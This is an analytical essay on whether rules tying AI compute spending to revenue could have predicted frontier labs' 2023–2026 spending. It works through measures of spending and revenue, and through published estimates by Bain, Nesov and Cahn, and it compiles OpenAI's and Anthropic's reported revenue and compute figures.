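# How far 2023–2026 frontier AI compute spending outran forecasting rules tied to revenue

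## Why forecasts of AI need a forecast of spending

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence predicts how capable models will be from the amount of computation developers will use to build them. This computation, called "compute", is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Chips cost money, so the forecaster must also predict how much developers will spend. One answer is that they can spend only some fraction of what AI has already earned. That answer can be checked against what frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, actually spent from 2023 to 2026. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

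Money enters through a simple identity:

training compute = dollars spent on training × computation per dollar

Training compute grows with both spending and chip performance per dollar. *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the group's direct estimate of fivefold. The match is a little looser than it looks, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Still, on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, rising spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives a similar result. In a typical year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips and ran them 1.53 times as long, both of which depend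 mostly on spending, and the chips were 1.41 times as fast.

Training compute matters because models get better with it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the standard finding that a model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls as a power of compute. The returns diminish steeply. By their calculation, halving the error rate on a fixed task takes roughly ninety times the training compute, which is nearly three years of growth at fivefold a year. They write the growth of a frontier model's "effective" compute as a product of three yearly factors:

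C(t) = C(0) × (investment × hardware efficiency × algorithms and data)^t

Only the first factor, spending, is a budget decision. It is also the largest factor that Epoch AI measures, and a forecaster who is right about chips and algorithms can still be years off by getting the budget wrong.

### Three ways to forecast the dollars

A trend forecast assumes that past growth will continue and takes no account of revenue. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, they projected a cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their method sets no limit on growth. Ten more years at 2.4-fold would bring the cost of a single run to about $6 trillion, several times the yearly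 revenue of the largest company in the world.

A revenue-tied rule supplies a brake. In its simplest form,

spending this year = φ × revenue last year

where φ, the budget fraction, is a number that the forecaster chooses. The thought behind it is that a business cannot go on for ever paying out more than it takes in, so when revenue slows, spending has to slow too. The rule has no place for outside money, though. A lab that has sold nothing yet gets a predicted budget of zero, whatever its investors are willing to put in.

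Look-ahead models assume that investors choose spending by the returns they expect. Their forecasts can differ greatly from those of a revenue-tied rule, even when both use the same fraction of revenue, φ. Suppose an industry earned $1 billion last year, earns $3 billion this year and will earn $9 billion next year. If φ is one half, the revenue-tied rule gives $0.5 billion of spending this year. Investors who foresee next year's revenue and commit half of it spend $4.5 billion, nine times as much. The weakness of look-ahead models is that outsiders seldom know what investors expected, so almost any level of spending can be explained afterwards by assuming they were hopeful enough.

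All three methods can share the idea that revenue from AI pays for its improvement. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI analysts You and Bye (2026) describe a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute and compute makes better AI. They count both revenue and "the investments motivated by that revenue" as funding for the loop, but a rule tied strictly to revenue leaves out those investments.

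While revenue grows at a steady rate, the three methods can forecast the same growth in spending and differ only in its level. When revenue growth changes, they forecast different growth. If revenue stops growing, for example, the trend forecast keeps rising, the revenue-tied forecast flattens a year later, and the look-ahead model has spending flatten before the stop if investors see it coming.

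### Five measures of spending

Even when the figures are available, "spending on compute" can mean at least five things, and the amounts for one lab in one year may differ by a factor of ten or more.

Published estimates of what a model cost usually refer to its final training run, the single run that produces the released model. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list its other components as experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that the lab never releases. They put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the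 compute of its final run, much less than OpenAI's multiple of about ten. Part of the difference is that they looked at the development of one model, whereas Denain and Wu looked at a company's whole research programme. Even so, no fixed multiplier can convert one measure into the other.

The compute bill is what a lab spends on compute in a year, for research and for serving users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A bigger bill does not always buy proportionally more computation. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic was paying significantly more for compute on short-term contracts than on its multi-year deals, so the "computation per dollar" in the identity above depends partly on how far ahead a lab signs its contracts.

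Cluster cost is the up-front price of the data centre and chips a lab uses to train its models. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion. The lab may never pay this sum, because the owner is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud and data-centre company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The lab then pays rent, which goes into its compute bill. The labs' spending also cannot be inferred from the hyperscalers' total investment, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs.

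A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years. Many such contracts are hard or impossible to cancel, and some are "take-or-pay", so the lab owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The totals are large because they cover many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for compute. About $70.7 billion of that is due within twelve months, and payments on the rest run as late as 2045. Dividing the whole sum by one year's revenue therefore compares two decades of payments with one year of income.

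### Why a $5 billion cluster can host a $400 million run

People easily confuse the cost of a cluster with the cost of a training run, because both involve the same machines. Suppose a lab called Alder buys a cluster for $5 billion, expects it to be useful for four years, and uses all of it for three months to train a model. The run costs about $310 million, not $5 billion, because it uses only three of the cluster's forty-eight months of useful life, and the chips are still there afterwards. Spreading the cost of a purchase over its useful life is called amortisation.

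Chips lose value faster when they are new, because better ones keep arriving, and Cottier and colleagues allow for that. They let the value of hardware fall by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% of it after twelve months. The amortised cost of a run is the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, approximately

value at the start × length of the run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

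For Alder that is $5 billion × 0.25 × 0.32, or about $400 million. Both figures are somewhat high if part of the $5 billion paid for buildings, which outlast chips. But Cottier and colleagues found that costs are about twice as high on average at public cloud prices, so the same run might cost $800 million on rented hardware. For GPT-4, a real case, they estimate $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million for the run, a ratio of twenty.

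### Recognised and run-rate revenue

"Revenue" in a revenue-tied rule is also ambiguous, because it can mean recognised revenue or run-rate revenue. Recognised revenue is what a company's accounts record for a period. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The two figures match when sales are steady but differ when sales grow fast.

Suppose a company called Alder has an annual revenue run rate that grows exponentially from $1 billion on 1 January to $3 billion on 31 December. Its recognised revenue for the year is the total of each day's sales, (3 − 1) / ln 3, or about $1.8 billion. If its run rate keeps tripling each year, it will reach $5.2 billion by the end of the following June, while revenue for the last full year will still be $1.8 billion. Two people citing "Alder's revenue" could then give figures that differ by nearly a factor of three.

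Anthropic's filing shows the same effect. EconoTimes reports a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and recognised revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to September. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted in Willison (2026), the run rate is calculated by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying a month of subscriptions by 12, and adding the two. Other companies may count differently. Read literally, a rule about money "already earned" should use recognised revenue. Using the run rate instead raises the prediction, which favours the rule in a period when it underpredicts spending.

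### Backtests and the underprediction factor

A backtest applies a forecasting method to years that have already passed. The forecaster picks a date, say the end of 2023, and gives the method only the revenue reported and the budget fraction, φ, proposed by then. The forecaster then compares the method's prediction for 2024 with what labs spent. The forecaster must restrict the inputs because dividing any year's spending by its revenue gives a φ that fits that year exactly. If the forecaster chooses φ with the 2024 figures in view, a match with 2024 is not evidence that the method works.

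Later reports can change a forecast's inputs. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion. A forecast dated September 2026 has to use the higher, mistaken figure, because that is the one the forecaster would have had, but the outcome should use the best later estimate. Timing also matters because labs pay for a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu match each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later. When revenue triples every year, a slip of one quarter shifts the revenue figure by about 30%. Even when handled carefully, four years of data from a handful of labs, all buying in the same boom, make a small sample.

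The underprediction factor measures the miss:

underprediction factor = actual spending / predicted spending

A ratio above 1 means the prediction was too low. Alder's case shows how much the answer depends on the choice of measure. If φ is one half, the rule predicts $0.9 billion from last year's recognised revenue or $1.5 billion from the run rate at the end of that year. Over the following year, Alder uses its cluster to train its model for three months and to run experiments for the other nine. It also rents $1.75 billion of chips elsewhere to serve users and signs a $20 billion lease on a future data centre.

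| Measure | Alder's figure | Factor, recognised revenue | Factor, run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $0.3 billion | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R&D compute | $1.25 billion | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Compute bill | $3 billion | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Cluster cost | $5 billion | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Compute commitment | $20 billion | 22 | 13 |

For the same lab and year, the same rule gives a prediction that is three times too high for the final training run and more than twenty times too low for the commitment. For R&D compute, the prediction is too high or too low depending on which revenue figure is used. A claim that a revenue-tied rule failed or held up therefore means little unless it specifies the measure of spending and the revenue figure.

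A forecast that underestimates training spending but is otherwise right predicts each level of training compute too late. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so underestimating spending by a factor of two in every year makes the forecast about five months late, and a factor of ten makes it about seventeen months late. If the factor grows each year, the forecast also underestimates the growth rate of compute, and the delay gets longer in later years.

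## Rules that tie compute spending to revenue

Forecasters can link compute spending to revenue in at least four ways. They can assume that spending is a fixed share of revenue, assume that it grows as fast as revenue, calculate how much computing capacity the revenue would pay for, or calculate how much revenue past spending needs in order to pay off. The second and third rules have produced hedged estimates of future spending. The other two come from analysts who were judging spending plans, so anyone backtesting them has to turn them into forecasts that those analysts never made.

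### A fixed share of revenue

The proportional rule is the simplest. With S for spending on compute, R for AI revenue and t for the year, it reads:

S(t) = φ × R(t − 1)

The consultancy Bain has published something close to a value for φ, the budget fraction. *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) starts from a worldwide demand of 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, where one gigawatt is the electrical power of a very large data centre. Bain estimates that building for that demand would cost about $500 billion a year. Using the ratios of capital spending to revenue that it considers sustainable for cloud providers, it concludes that this spending corresponds to $2 trillion of yearly revenue, which makes φ one quarter. Bain estimates that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and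 reinvested the savings from using AI elsewhere in their business. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures with the same ratio, in which spending heads for $1.5 trillion a year and needs $6 trillion of yearly revenue by 2031.

Bain took the spending as given and worked out the revenue. It did not predict that companies would spend a quarter of their revenue. The backtest reverses Bain's calculation, going from last year's revenue to this year's spending.

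A rule that applies φ to the previous year's revenue predicts too little spending when revenue is growing, even if the ratio is correct. Suppose a company spends exactly a quarter of each year's revenue, and its revenue triples from $4 billion to $12 billion. It spends $3 billion in the second year, but the rule with φ at one quarter predicts $1 billion. The prediction is too low by a factor of three, and in general this part of the error equals the growth factor of revenue. A forecaster could correct for it by multiplying φ by the growth factor expected this year, but the rule would then depend on a revenue forecast instead of only on money already earned.

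### Growth that matches revenue

The growth-matching rule does without φ and carries forward whatever ratio of spending to revenue a lab already has:

S(t) = S(t − 1) × R(t − 1) / R(t − 2)

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, reasoned similarly in 2025 while discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He estimated that OpenAI's latest funding round would pay for a data-centre campus costing about $30 billion, and people expected the company to earn $12 billion that year. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, was due a year and a half after the current one. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time, to $60 billion. Scaling the campus cost by the same factor gives $150 billion.

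Nesov did not expect that campus to appear on schedule. He noted that the buyer would also have to raise "this kind of absurd amount of money". Nvidia would have needed to expect the order months or years in advance, and a buyer might save some of the money for the improved version of Rubin due soon afterwards. He thought it more likely that somewhat less than $150 billion would go into the first version in 2027. The estimate is best read as what revenue growth might justify to investors if nothing else got in the way.

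It also applies only to the cost of the cluster. Three or four months of training would use up only about $15 billion of the $150 billion system's value, so the same argument implies that the final training run would cost about a tenth as much as the cluster.

A forecast that ties spending to revenue can be higher than one that extends the spending trend. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov estimated that the cost of the largest training systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, $30 billion would grow to about $108 billion in eighteen months, but he got $150 billion by matching spending to revenue.

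His version is looser than the formula above because it includes revenue the company had not yet earned. The $60 billion represents sales between the summers of 2026 and 2027, but investors would have had to commit the money late in 2026, paying partly for future sales, as in a look-ahead model. The formula that uses only completed years was again constructed for the backtest. OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, so a forecaster using that formula at the end of 2024 would have multiplied the company's 2024 spending by four to predict 2025.

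Growth-matching depends heavily on its starting year. If a lab signed for an unusually large campus that year, the deal inflates every later prediction. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that a lab will spend less per dollar of sales as it matures.

### Capacity that revenue can cover

An affordability rule converts a budget into computing capacity:

G = φ × R / c

where G is the number of gigawatts a lab can run all year and c is the cost of one gigawatt for a year. Nesov is the source here too. He thought it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach revenue of about $100 billion through wider adoption alone, with models not much better than those they already had. He put the cost of using a one-gigawatt campus at $10–15 billion a year under a long-term commitment, and concluded that each company might afford about 5 gigawatts in total.

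Nesov did not state a budget fraction, but his numbers imply that a lab could spend between half and three quarters of its revenue on compute, since five gigawatts cost $50–75 billion out of $100 billion in revenue. This is the proportional rule applied to the compute bill, with the result given in gigawatts instead of dollars. Gigawatts are convenient because forecasts of AI progress need an amount of computation, not a sum of money, but the result then depends on the price of compute. A lab that paid $20 billion for a gigawatt-year, perhaps because it had signed its contracts late, would get only 2.5 to 3.75 gigawatts from the same budget.

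Nesov called this estimate conservative and meant it to describe the level where a lab might settle. He wrote that "burning cash is normal/healthy for startups", and he thought companies as large as Google and Meta could support spending on this scale whatever their AI products earned. His figure of 5 gigawatts implied a slowdown, because if the trend at the time had continued, each company would have used that much for a single training system by 2028.

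In a later estimate, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov projects AI companies' compute without using revenue. He puts the capacity that each leading company controls directly at 1–2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 3–4 at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027. For later years he follows the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of the world's AI compute, which takes each company to 40 gigawatts in 2030. He bases the 2026 figure on "multiple less-specific clues and interpolation", including chip contracts and remarks by industry analysts. At his earlier prices, 10 gigawatts would cost $100–150 billion a year, and a lab that kept to the earlier share of revenue would need sales of about $200 billion to pay for them.

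### Revenue that past spending needs

The payback test runs from spending to revenue. The venture investor David Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, set it out in September 2023, starting from Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which were then heading for $50 billion a year:

revenue needed = yearly chip sales × 2 × 2

The first doubling covers the rest of the data centre, because Cahn estimated that every dollar spent on chips goes with another for energy and other costs. The second allows the business using the chips a 50% gross margin. The result is $200 billion. Cahn compared this with deliberately generous guesses about sales, which he called "dummy assumptions", such as $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple. Even these left a gap of at least $125 billion.

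Cahn has repeated the exercise as chip sales have grown. *AI's $600B Question*, which he wrote for Sequoia Capital in June 2024, put the required revenue at $600 billion, and a year later the figure was $840 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion. As a check, Cahn doubles the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 and gets the same number. He calls these calculations "napkin math" and expects the version based on Nvidia's chips to give increasingly low estimates, because it leaves out chips that other companies design and because memory has become so expensive.

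Each of these totals is the revenue that one year's building must bring in over the life of the equipment, so it can't be compared directly with a year's sales. The four add up to roughly $3 trillion, which is Cahn's figure for everything built since ChatGPT appeared. The totals also can't be compared with one lab's revenue, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

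The payback test applies to money already spent, and Cahn offers no formula for next year's spending. In 2024 he wrongly expected Nvidia's next chip to set off "a final surge in demand", but his 2026 essay describes spending that accelerated again.

Still, the test implies a limit on the fraction of revenue an industry can spend on new data centres. Suppose an industry builds $100 billion of data centres every year, and they last four years. Each year's data centres must earn $200 billion over their life, or $50 billion a year. Four years' worth are in service at any time, so the industry needs revenue of $200 billion a year and can spend half of it on new data centres. The fraction would be the same for any other lifetime.

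A growing industry can spend far more and still pass the test. If annual spending on data centres has tripled every year to reach $100 billion, the data centres in service cost about $148 billion and need to earn $74 billion this year. If they earn that, the industry is spending 1.35 times its revenue and is exactly on course to pay back its investors, provided that sales hold up for the rest of the equipment's life. Spending above revenue therefore doesn't by itself show that an industry has overbuilt.

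### The accelerator and the cash-flow evidence

Economists have tied investment to sales for more than a century. John Maurice Clark, an American economist, set out what became the accelerator theory in 1917. In its simple form, firms want a stock of capital in fixed proportion to their sales, so new investment depends on how much sales have grown:

K(t) = v × R(t)

investment = K(t) − K(t − 1) = v × (R(t) − R(t − 1))

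plus whatever it takes to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose v is 2 and sales go from $1 billion to $3 billion to $9 billion. Investment is $4 billion in the second year and $12 billion in the third, four times the previous year's sales both times. Steady growth makes the accelerator look just like the proportional rule, with a φ of v multiplied by the growth in sales. An ordinary-looking $2 of equipment per dollar of sales can thus produce a φ of 4.

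If sales stay at $9 billion in the fourth year, the proportional rule with φ at 4 predicts $36 billion of spending, while the accelerator predicts none beyond replacement. The accelerator predicts lower investment when sales growth slows, but the proportional rule predicts lower spending only after sales fall.

Other research asks whether firms invest more when they have more cash. In a market without frictions they would not, because any good project could find outside money. In 1988 Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen compared American manufacturers and found that investment followed cash flow most closely in firms that paid small dividends, which they took to be the firms short of outside finance. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales re-examined the low-dividend firms in 1997 and found the closest link among those that seemed least short of money, so economists still dispute what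 the correlation means. Owen Lamont avoided part of this problem the same year by studying oil companies' investment outside oil. He found that the companies cut this investment too when the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

Lamont's result is the most useful one here, but it only partly supports a revenue-tied rule. It suggests that spending depends on available cash, though the cash came from a different business. By analogy, AI spending at Google or Meta should follow advertising profits, and a rule based only on AI revenue would miss most of that money. For OpenAI or Anthropic, available cash includes money investors have recently put in.

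### Choosing the budget fraction

A forecaster can estimate φ from the spending of mature firms. For the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported research and development costs of $12.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, or about 10%. For 2024, Meta reported $43.9 billion on $164.5 billion, or about 27%. These costs include salaries, so the share of revenue spent on compute is smaller. A forecaster can instead use the lab's own history, as Nesov in effect did with OpenAI.

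The largest candidate is twenty-five times the smallest. Each is a ratio to the same year's revenue, so the third column converts it to a φ for the previous year's revenue, assuming revenue triples.

| Origin of the ratio | Share of same year's revenue | φ on last year's revenue | What the figure was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all R&D | 0.10 | 0.3 | Company accounts |
| Bain, cloud capital spending | 0.25 | 0.75 | Revenue that planned building would need |
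| Meta, all R&D | 0.27 | 0.8 | Company accounts |
| Cahn's test, industry with steady spending | 0.5 | 1.5 | Judging money already spent |
| Nesov, affordable gigawatts | 0.5–0.75 | 1.5–2.25 | Conservative estimate of capacity |
| Nesov, OpenAI's campus | 2.5 | 7.5 | Conditional estimate of cluster cost |

The rows also measure different kinds of spending. A research share applies to R&D compute, Bain's ratio to the cost of building clusters, and Nesov's gigawatts to the compute bill. Applying a research share to cluster cost would guarantee a large miss, even without considering investors.

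With φ below 1, predicted spending is always less than the previous year's revenue, as it would be for a company that funds itself from sales. A φ taken from a start-up assumes that investors cover much of the spending, which makes sense only while sales are growing quickly. Suppose a lab earns $4 billion, $12 billion and $18 billion in three successive years. With φ at 7.5, the rule predicts spending of $30 billion in the second year, or 2.5 times that year's revenue. In the third year it predicts $90 billion, five times revenue, which assumes that investors will put in at least $72 billion even as growth slows. With φ at 0.75, the predictions are $3 billion and $9 billion, which assumes that the lab hardly needs investors.

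It is hard to choose a constant φ that fits both stages of a company's life, and the choice greatly affects forecast dates. While revenue triples every year, forecasters whose values of φ differ tenfold will predict the same growth rate for spending, but their dates for when it reaches any given level will differ by about two years.

### The best case for a revenue limit

The strongest argument for these rules is that investors eventually need revenue to justify their spending. Some critics of Cahn's first essay compared AI data centres to railways, where builders laid track first and the traffic followed. Cahn agreed in part, but pointed to two differences that make waiting expensive. The owner of the only line between two cities can charge for its use, whereas computing time is becoming a commodity sold by the hour. Chips also lose value much faster than track, so revenue that arrives ten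 years late can still reward a railway's owner but is little use to someone whose chips are obsolete after four. Cahn also noted that many railway investors lost their money.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov considers how the supply of capital limits growth in training compute. He starts with OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which he expected to cost $22–28 billion by 2026, and assumes that the cost of training systems keeps growing 2.35-fold a year. A system would then cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably could not happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once funding stops growing, training compute grows only as computation gets cheaper, and its growth falls from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. On his figures, training compute grows some 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next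 2,000-fold takes until about 2050.

Readers challenged the length of that slowdown. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand weakened, so each dollar would buy more compute. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely might cut costs by 60% and take about three years off the twenty-two. He also doubted that the adjustment would be smooth, and expected a painful bust in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

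The argument is good for the 2030s but supports the rules much less for 2023 to 2026. Nesov's limit arrives around 2029 and applies only if AI has not by then become what he calls "a transformative commercial success". Until then, on his account, investors can keep funding growth that revenue does not cover. A rule that sets this year's budget from last year's sales needs the stronger premise that investors are unwilling or unable to wait even a year or two. Chip depreciation and the finite supply of capital do not establish that premise.

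Revenue may also influence investors mainly as evidence of how much AI could eventually earn. In a study of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI suggested that a model such as GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year could help convince labs and their backers that far larger runs were worth paying for. The potential return was a share of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year, which is far more than any AI company's revenue. Epoch AI left open whether companies would really invest on that scale, calling the question "ultimately outside the scope of this article". If revenue does work this way, a dollar of sales can bring in many dollars of investment when investors didn't expect it, but very few when they did.

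## What the labs earned and what they paid for compute

Testing a revenue-tied rule requires figures over time for what a lab earned and what it spent on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most complete records. The figures for xAI are patchier, and Google and Meta do not report their AI revenue.

In the table below, "audited" figures come from annual accounts checked by an outside auditor. "Reported" figures are ones that a company gave to investors or regulators without an audit, or that journalists obtained. "Estimated" figures are calculated from other figures. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

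| Lab | Period | Recognised revenue | Compute expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 | 0.03 (reported) | 0.42 (reported) |
| OpenAI | 2023 | about 1 (reported) | n/a |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 3.7 (audited) | about 7 (estimated) |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13.07 (audited) | about 17 (estimated) |
| OpenAI | Q2 2026 | 6.7 (estimated) | n/a |
| OpenAI | Q3 2026 | 10.0 (reported) | about 12 (estimated) |
| Anthropic | 2022 | about 0 (estimated) | n/a |
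| Anthropic | 2023 | 0.041 (audited) | n/a |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 0.386 (audited) | 2.4 (estimated) |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4.585 (audited) | 7.33 (audited) |
| Anthropic | Q1–Q3 2026 | 33.24 (reported) | 18.81 (reported) |

Without compute figures for 2023, a backtest of the proportional rule can start with 2024 spending, but a backtest of the growth-matching rule has to start with 2025 spending.

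### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published its accounts. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron obtained audited statements for two years, and Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, lists them line by line. The Financial Times verified the documents independently, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays the newspaper's matching totals for 2025. These are the main lines, in billions of dollars:

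| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Part paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

None of these lines shows compute spending alone. Cost of revenue is mostly what OpenAI pays to run its models for customers. Research and development includes compute for experiments and training, but also researchers' salaries, their share awards and purchases of data. The $19.18 billion therefore overstates R&D compute, because it includes a large payroll.

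The payments to Microsoft are a better guide, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely went to training models. The total of $17.2 billion could still be higher or lower than the actual compute bill. It leaves out other suppliers, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, which signed a large contract with OpenAI in 2025. It may also include money that bought no compute, since OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue and may record that share as a cost of revenue. Adding all of research and development to all of cost of revenue gives a ceiling of about $27 billion. The true figure is probably well below that, because staff pay must account for several billion dollars of it.

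Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and $2 billion on running models for users. Both amounts are consistent with the audited accounts. Subtracting $5 billion from the research line leaves $2.8 billion for staff and everything else, which is plausible for a company of OpenAI's size. Audited revenue was $3.7 billion, slightly less than the $4 billion often quoted.

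Figures for the earlier years come from press reports. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in January 2023 that OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and costs of about $416 million for computing and data. The accounts for 2022 were not yet final, and the cost figure includes some data purchases. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it had almost no effect on that year's sales. OpenAI's 2023 revenue is usually estimated at about $1 billion.

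OpenAI's 2026 figures come from what it told investors. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, or 150% of revenue, and $10.9 billion in the third, or 109%. Dividing $10.1 billion by 1.5 gives second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion.

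Adding revenue and loss gives costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. Those sums exclude pay in shares, which would add $2.6 billion in the third quarter, for a total of $23.5 billion. About half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. The same share of $23.5 billion would be about $12 billion, the compute estimate in the table. That estimate is the weakest number in the table, because OpenAI has since added other suppliers and its mix of costs may have changed.

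### Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are better because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before such a sale. A week later it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Yearly accounts in these filings must be audited, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 results are unaudited.

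*Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. For 2025, *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $4.585 billion, almost twelve times the 2024 figure. Anthropic first put its Claude models on general sale in March 2023, so its 2022 revenue was close to zero.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic reports compute separately, as "compute and infrastructure". It spent $7.33 billion on this in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises Reuters' reading of a draft, which found that compute spending had tripled from 2024. The 2024 figure was therefore about $2.4 billion. This is consistent with total expenses of about $3.4 billion that year, the sum of Anthropic's $2.98 billion operating loss and $386 million of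 revenue.

The published totals, growth rates and ratios are enough to work out the figures for every quarter since the start of 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and everything in the table is reported unless marked as estimated.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | 0.94 (estimated) |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787 | 1.39 (estimated) |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 2.05 (estimated) |
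| Q4 2025 | 2.040 (estimated) | 2.95 (estimated) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 3.39 (estimated) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 5.56 (estimated) |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 9.863 |

The fourth-quarter 2025 revenue figure of $2.04 billion is the year's total minus the $2.545 billion earned in the first nine months. The second-quarter figure comes from documents seen by Fortune (2026).

The compute column takes more steps:

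- For the first quarter of 2025, Parekh gives spending of about $2.51 for each dollar of revenue, and $376 million × 2.51 is $0.94 billion.
- In the third quarter of 2026, compute spending was 382% higher than a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Dividing $9.863 billion by 4.82 gives $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2025.
- Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Taking away the two quarters above leaves $1.39 billion for the second quarter, and taking the nine months from the year's $7.33 billion leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth.
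- Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times compute expense, so compute cost $5.56 billion. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.808 billion, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter.

Two other published figures agree with these results. Parekh puts growth in compute costs at 300% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which matches the fourfold rise from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a revenue-to-compute ratio of 0.69 for the fourth quarter of 2025, the same as the estimates in the table.

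Over the twelve months to September 2026, the latest full year available, Anthropic earned $35.3 billion and spent $21.8 billion on compute. Its compute spending rose from $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.86 billion in the third. About $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went to short-term contracts, which are more expensive, so computing capacity grew less than spending did.

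Anthropic's reported compute spending covers both research and serving customers, so it does not show how much the company spent on R&D compute. Sacra warns that, for the same reason, the figure cannot be used to work out the profit on each sale. OpenAI's accounts separate research from serving customers but mix compute with salaries.

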